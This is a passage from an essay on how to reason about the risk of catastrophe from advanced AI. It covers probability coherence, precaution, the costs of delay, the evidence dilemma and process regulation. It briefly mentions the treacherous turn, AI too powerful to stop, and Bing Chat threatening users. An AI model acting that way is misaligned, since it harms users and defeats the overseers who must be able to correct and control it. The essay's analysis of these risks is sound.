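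Cowen's appeals to fire and printing are also analogies, so he can't use them if none can be trusted. Without them, he has to show that every slower approach to AI development is unavailable or worse, and there are many between stopping and going ahead at full speed. OpenAI chose one when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, although a delay by one company is much easier to arrange than a worldwide one.

Alexander's own rule has a similar problem. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But if we are totally uncertain whether AI will kill people, rule them or leave them alone, we can't give each outcome 50%, because only one can happen and the total would be 150%. He puts the chance of extinction at 33% after much thought, but someone who is just as uncertain and doesn't share his judgement has no reason to adopt that number.

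### What doubt does to an estimate

Distrust of analogies is therefore no reason for a low estimate of the risk. In fact, it makes a very low estimate harder to defend. As we saw earlier, a person who sees a 10% chance that she will later be justified in assigning at least 5% should already put the risk at 0.5% or more. In general, if p is her present probability of catastrophe, and q is the chance that she will later be justified in assigning at least r, then

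p ≥ q × r.

This assumes that her present probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. That is reasonable if she expects her later probabilities to reflect better evidence and sound thinking. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith gives the exception of a person who is afraid of flying and knows that once on board he will think a crash much more likely. He shouldn't raise his estimate now, because his later one won't be justified.

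The assumption doesn't prevent people from expecting to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from the AI researcher Katja Grace. A man in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall there is big enough to kill him, so he puts his risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. He is therefore 80% confident that he will pass that point without seeing a sign and raise his estimate to 10%. If he does see the sign, his estimate will fall to zero. The average is still 8%, so he can't consistently expect his estimate to jump to 50% at that point.

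Nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their probability for a claim will rise x-fold. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk from AI at one in five million. Someone with that estimate should think there is at most a one-in-10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2%. Being that sure about future evidence would require knowing a great deal about AI, and someone who has dismissed every analogy has given up one way of learning about it.

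The same reasoning limits very high estimates of catastrophe. Suppose a pessimist sees a 10% chance that future research will justify a 30% probability of survival. The pessimist must then already give survival at least a 3% chance, and so can't put catastrophe above 97%. Carlsmith once overheard someone say that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. This is inconsistent, because if seeing a sign of danger would raise an estimate, not seeing it should lower the estimate at least a little. Allowing for the possibility that an argument is flawed also makes extreme estimates harder to justify.

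Estimates in the middle can have a different fault. Ben Garfinkel (writing as bgarfinkel) observes that people who study threats to human existence tend to worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. Someone who hears of such a threat may at first give it a 10% chance, then keep that figure because nobody can work out enough to change it. Someone who holds that estimate should think that, if they learned the full truth tomorrow, there would be a 90% chance of finding that the catastrophe wasn't coming.

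None of this would persuade a critic who rejects numerical probabilities here. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that estimating the probability of AGI risk is "not meaningful". On that view, there is no p for the inequality to constrain. The 10% in the example has the same problem, since it is a guess about what people will one day be justified in guessing.

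Carlsmith supports his rule with an imaginary bet. Before a new model appears, a woman thinks the risk of catastrophe would be 20% if the model proved frighteningly clever. She agrees that, in that case, she will sell a ticket for $30 that will pay the buyer $100 if the catastrophe happens. The model does prove frighteningly clever, but she now puts the risk at 50%, so she has to sell a ticket she values at $50 for $30. If she could have foreseen her change of mind, she shouldn't have made the deal. But the critic can refuse to name odds, and Carlsmith admits that it would be hard to collect on a bet that humanity will be destroyed.

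He also warns against taking small probabilities too seriously. A person asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰ and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. The second answer is ten billion times higher, but she has no new evidence to justify the change. She never had a precise probability in mind, and the same may be true of many people who give precise probabilities about AI.

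However, a critic who says that no probability is meaningful can't then call the risk negligible, or argue for going ahead because the risk is small. The critic needs a way to choose without saying how likely the outcomes are.

### Precaution and irreversible loss

One such way is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If people hold back from building advanced AI that would have been safe, they lose its benefits for a while but can build it later. If they build it and everyone dies, nobody can correct the mistake. So precaution favours holding back, and nobody has to estimate a probability to reach that conclusion.

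People who do use probabilities can reach the same advice. Suppose a delay would cost c, and would reveal any danger in time to prevent a loss of L. The delay is worthwhile if

p × L > c.

If the loss is 10,000 times as bad as the delay, waiting is better whenever the risk of the loss is above one in 10,000, provided people learn something useful while they wait. Otherwise, the delay is just as bad but doesn't prevent the loss.

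One objection to a strict rule of precaution is that it can forbid every option. If it counts every disaster that anyone can imagine, it forbids both building AI and banning it. Without advanced AI, people might fail to stop a pandemic that kills everyone, and Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, says that AI could help with other threats to human existence. Enforcing a worldwide ban could lead to a war or to a government with far too much power. Cowen complains that people who fear AI are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state because of a risk that is far from certain.

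A defender can reply that some restraints are easier to undo than others. A two-year pause that ends automatically has a less frightening worst case than a permanent ban, and it keeps open the option of building. This is a good answer to part of the objection, but somebody still has to judge whether a disaster during the pause is less likely than a disaster from going ahead. Even without exact numbers, that judgement requires some view about which danger is better supported, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

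The other serious objection is that remote possibilities can dominate the decision. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to an average of 8 deaths. If we also count a hundred trillion people who might otherwise live in the future, it amounts to about 100,000 deaths, and we can make the number as large as we like by assuming more future people. A person could then stop almost any project by inventing a terrible enough way for it to go wrong. It seems reasonable to ask for a plausible cause before counting a scenario, but people disagree about how plausible a scenario has to be, which raises Danaher's question about the treacherous turn again.

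Ignoring every scenario with a probability below, say, one in a million wouldn't solve this. Someone could divide a danger with a probability of 0.1% into 2,000 scenarios, each with a probability of one in two million, and then ignore them all. Any such limit should therefore apply to the total risk from a decision.

Delay can also cost a great many lives. In the comments on *Wizards and prophets of AI*, one reader said he would probably accept a 1% risk from AI if it would take 50 years to reduce it to 0.1%, because of all the people who would die in the meantime. About 60 million people die each year, which makes 3 billion in 50 years. Reducing the risk by 0.9 percentage points would save an average of

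0.009 × 8 billion = 72 million

of the people now alive. On these figures, going ahead would save more lives if AI prevented even one in 40 of the deaths. Counting future generations could easily reverse the result, since extinction would prevent them from existing and a delay wouldn't. But the same reader added that even the most optimistic experts he had seen put the risk far above 1%, where he would prefer to pause. So the argument for haste needs the low estimate that distrust of analogies can't provide.

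American state governments have hardly considered slowing or refusing the adoption of AI. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state policy reports, found that the reports largely left out these options and presented AI as unavoidable.

### Waiting for evidence

Many people would rather find out more before they choose between going ahead and taking precautions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an international scientific report on why this is difficult, a problem the international report calls the "evidence dilemma". Measures that governments take early, on limited evidence, may prove useless or unnecessary. But if governments wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in AI capabilities could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the danger.

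Casper and colleagues argue that demanding a lot of evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot, Bing Chat, that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem. Nobody had required it to publish a report on the cause, and it never did, so other researchers couldn't learn much from the incident.

A record without accidents can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say that this success led engineers to neglect warnings. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of failing at each launch would complete nine launches in a row with a probability of

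0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39.

So the nine successful launches were consistent with a risk that no airline would accept. Advanced AI doesn't yet have even one comparable trial.

Casper and colleagues also point to tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, where industries called for more research to delay regulation. These analogies concern how companies behave when regulation threatens their profits, which people have observed many times, so the Humean objection is much weaker against them than against a comparison between a superintelligence and a gorilla. The list is selective, though. To find out how often a call for more evidence is a bad sign, we would also have to count the cases in which the feared harm never came.

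Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what goes into food. Process rules govern how developers do it, as food companies must print nutrition facts on the packet. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, such as requiring developers to register their most advanced systems, report serious incidents, and let outsiders assess the risks. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required outside assessment.

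Critics usually complain that such rules are burdensome and will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that the paperwork is light, and that if stricter rules did follow, it would be because people found the information persuasive. This is a good answer, and both Cowen and a supporter of precaution could accept it without conceding anything about how dangerous AI is. However, a register can't stop a dangerous system. The information helps only if it arrives before the harm becomes irreversible and somebody has the power to act on it.

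Some of the information may not exist until developers build the system. Nobody can observe how an AI behaves when it is too strong to stop until such an AI exists, and by then it may be too late. Building more capable systems quickly to give researchers something to study makes sense only while each new system is weak enough for people to survive its failures.

The man in the boat has the same problem if a big waterfall sounds like a small one until he is almost over the edge. Watching and listening upstream won't help him, and he has to decide whether to get out without knowing which is ahead. If he can hear the difference from a safe distance, he can go on a little further and listen again. Carlsmith thinks AI will probably give some warning of its dangers and that people should look hard for it, but he also thinks things could look fairly fine until just before they go badly wrong.

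The most defensible way to gather evidence is therefore to take small steps, each only if there is good reason to think that people could recover from the worst failure at that stage. Developers would also have to say beforehand which test results would make them stop. Otherwise they could explain away each bad result and continue. The method would still fail if a system became dangerous in a single step. If nobody can rule that out, more testing of the earlier system won't settle whether to build the next one, and people have to decide how much risk they are willing to impose on everyone else.
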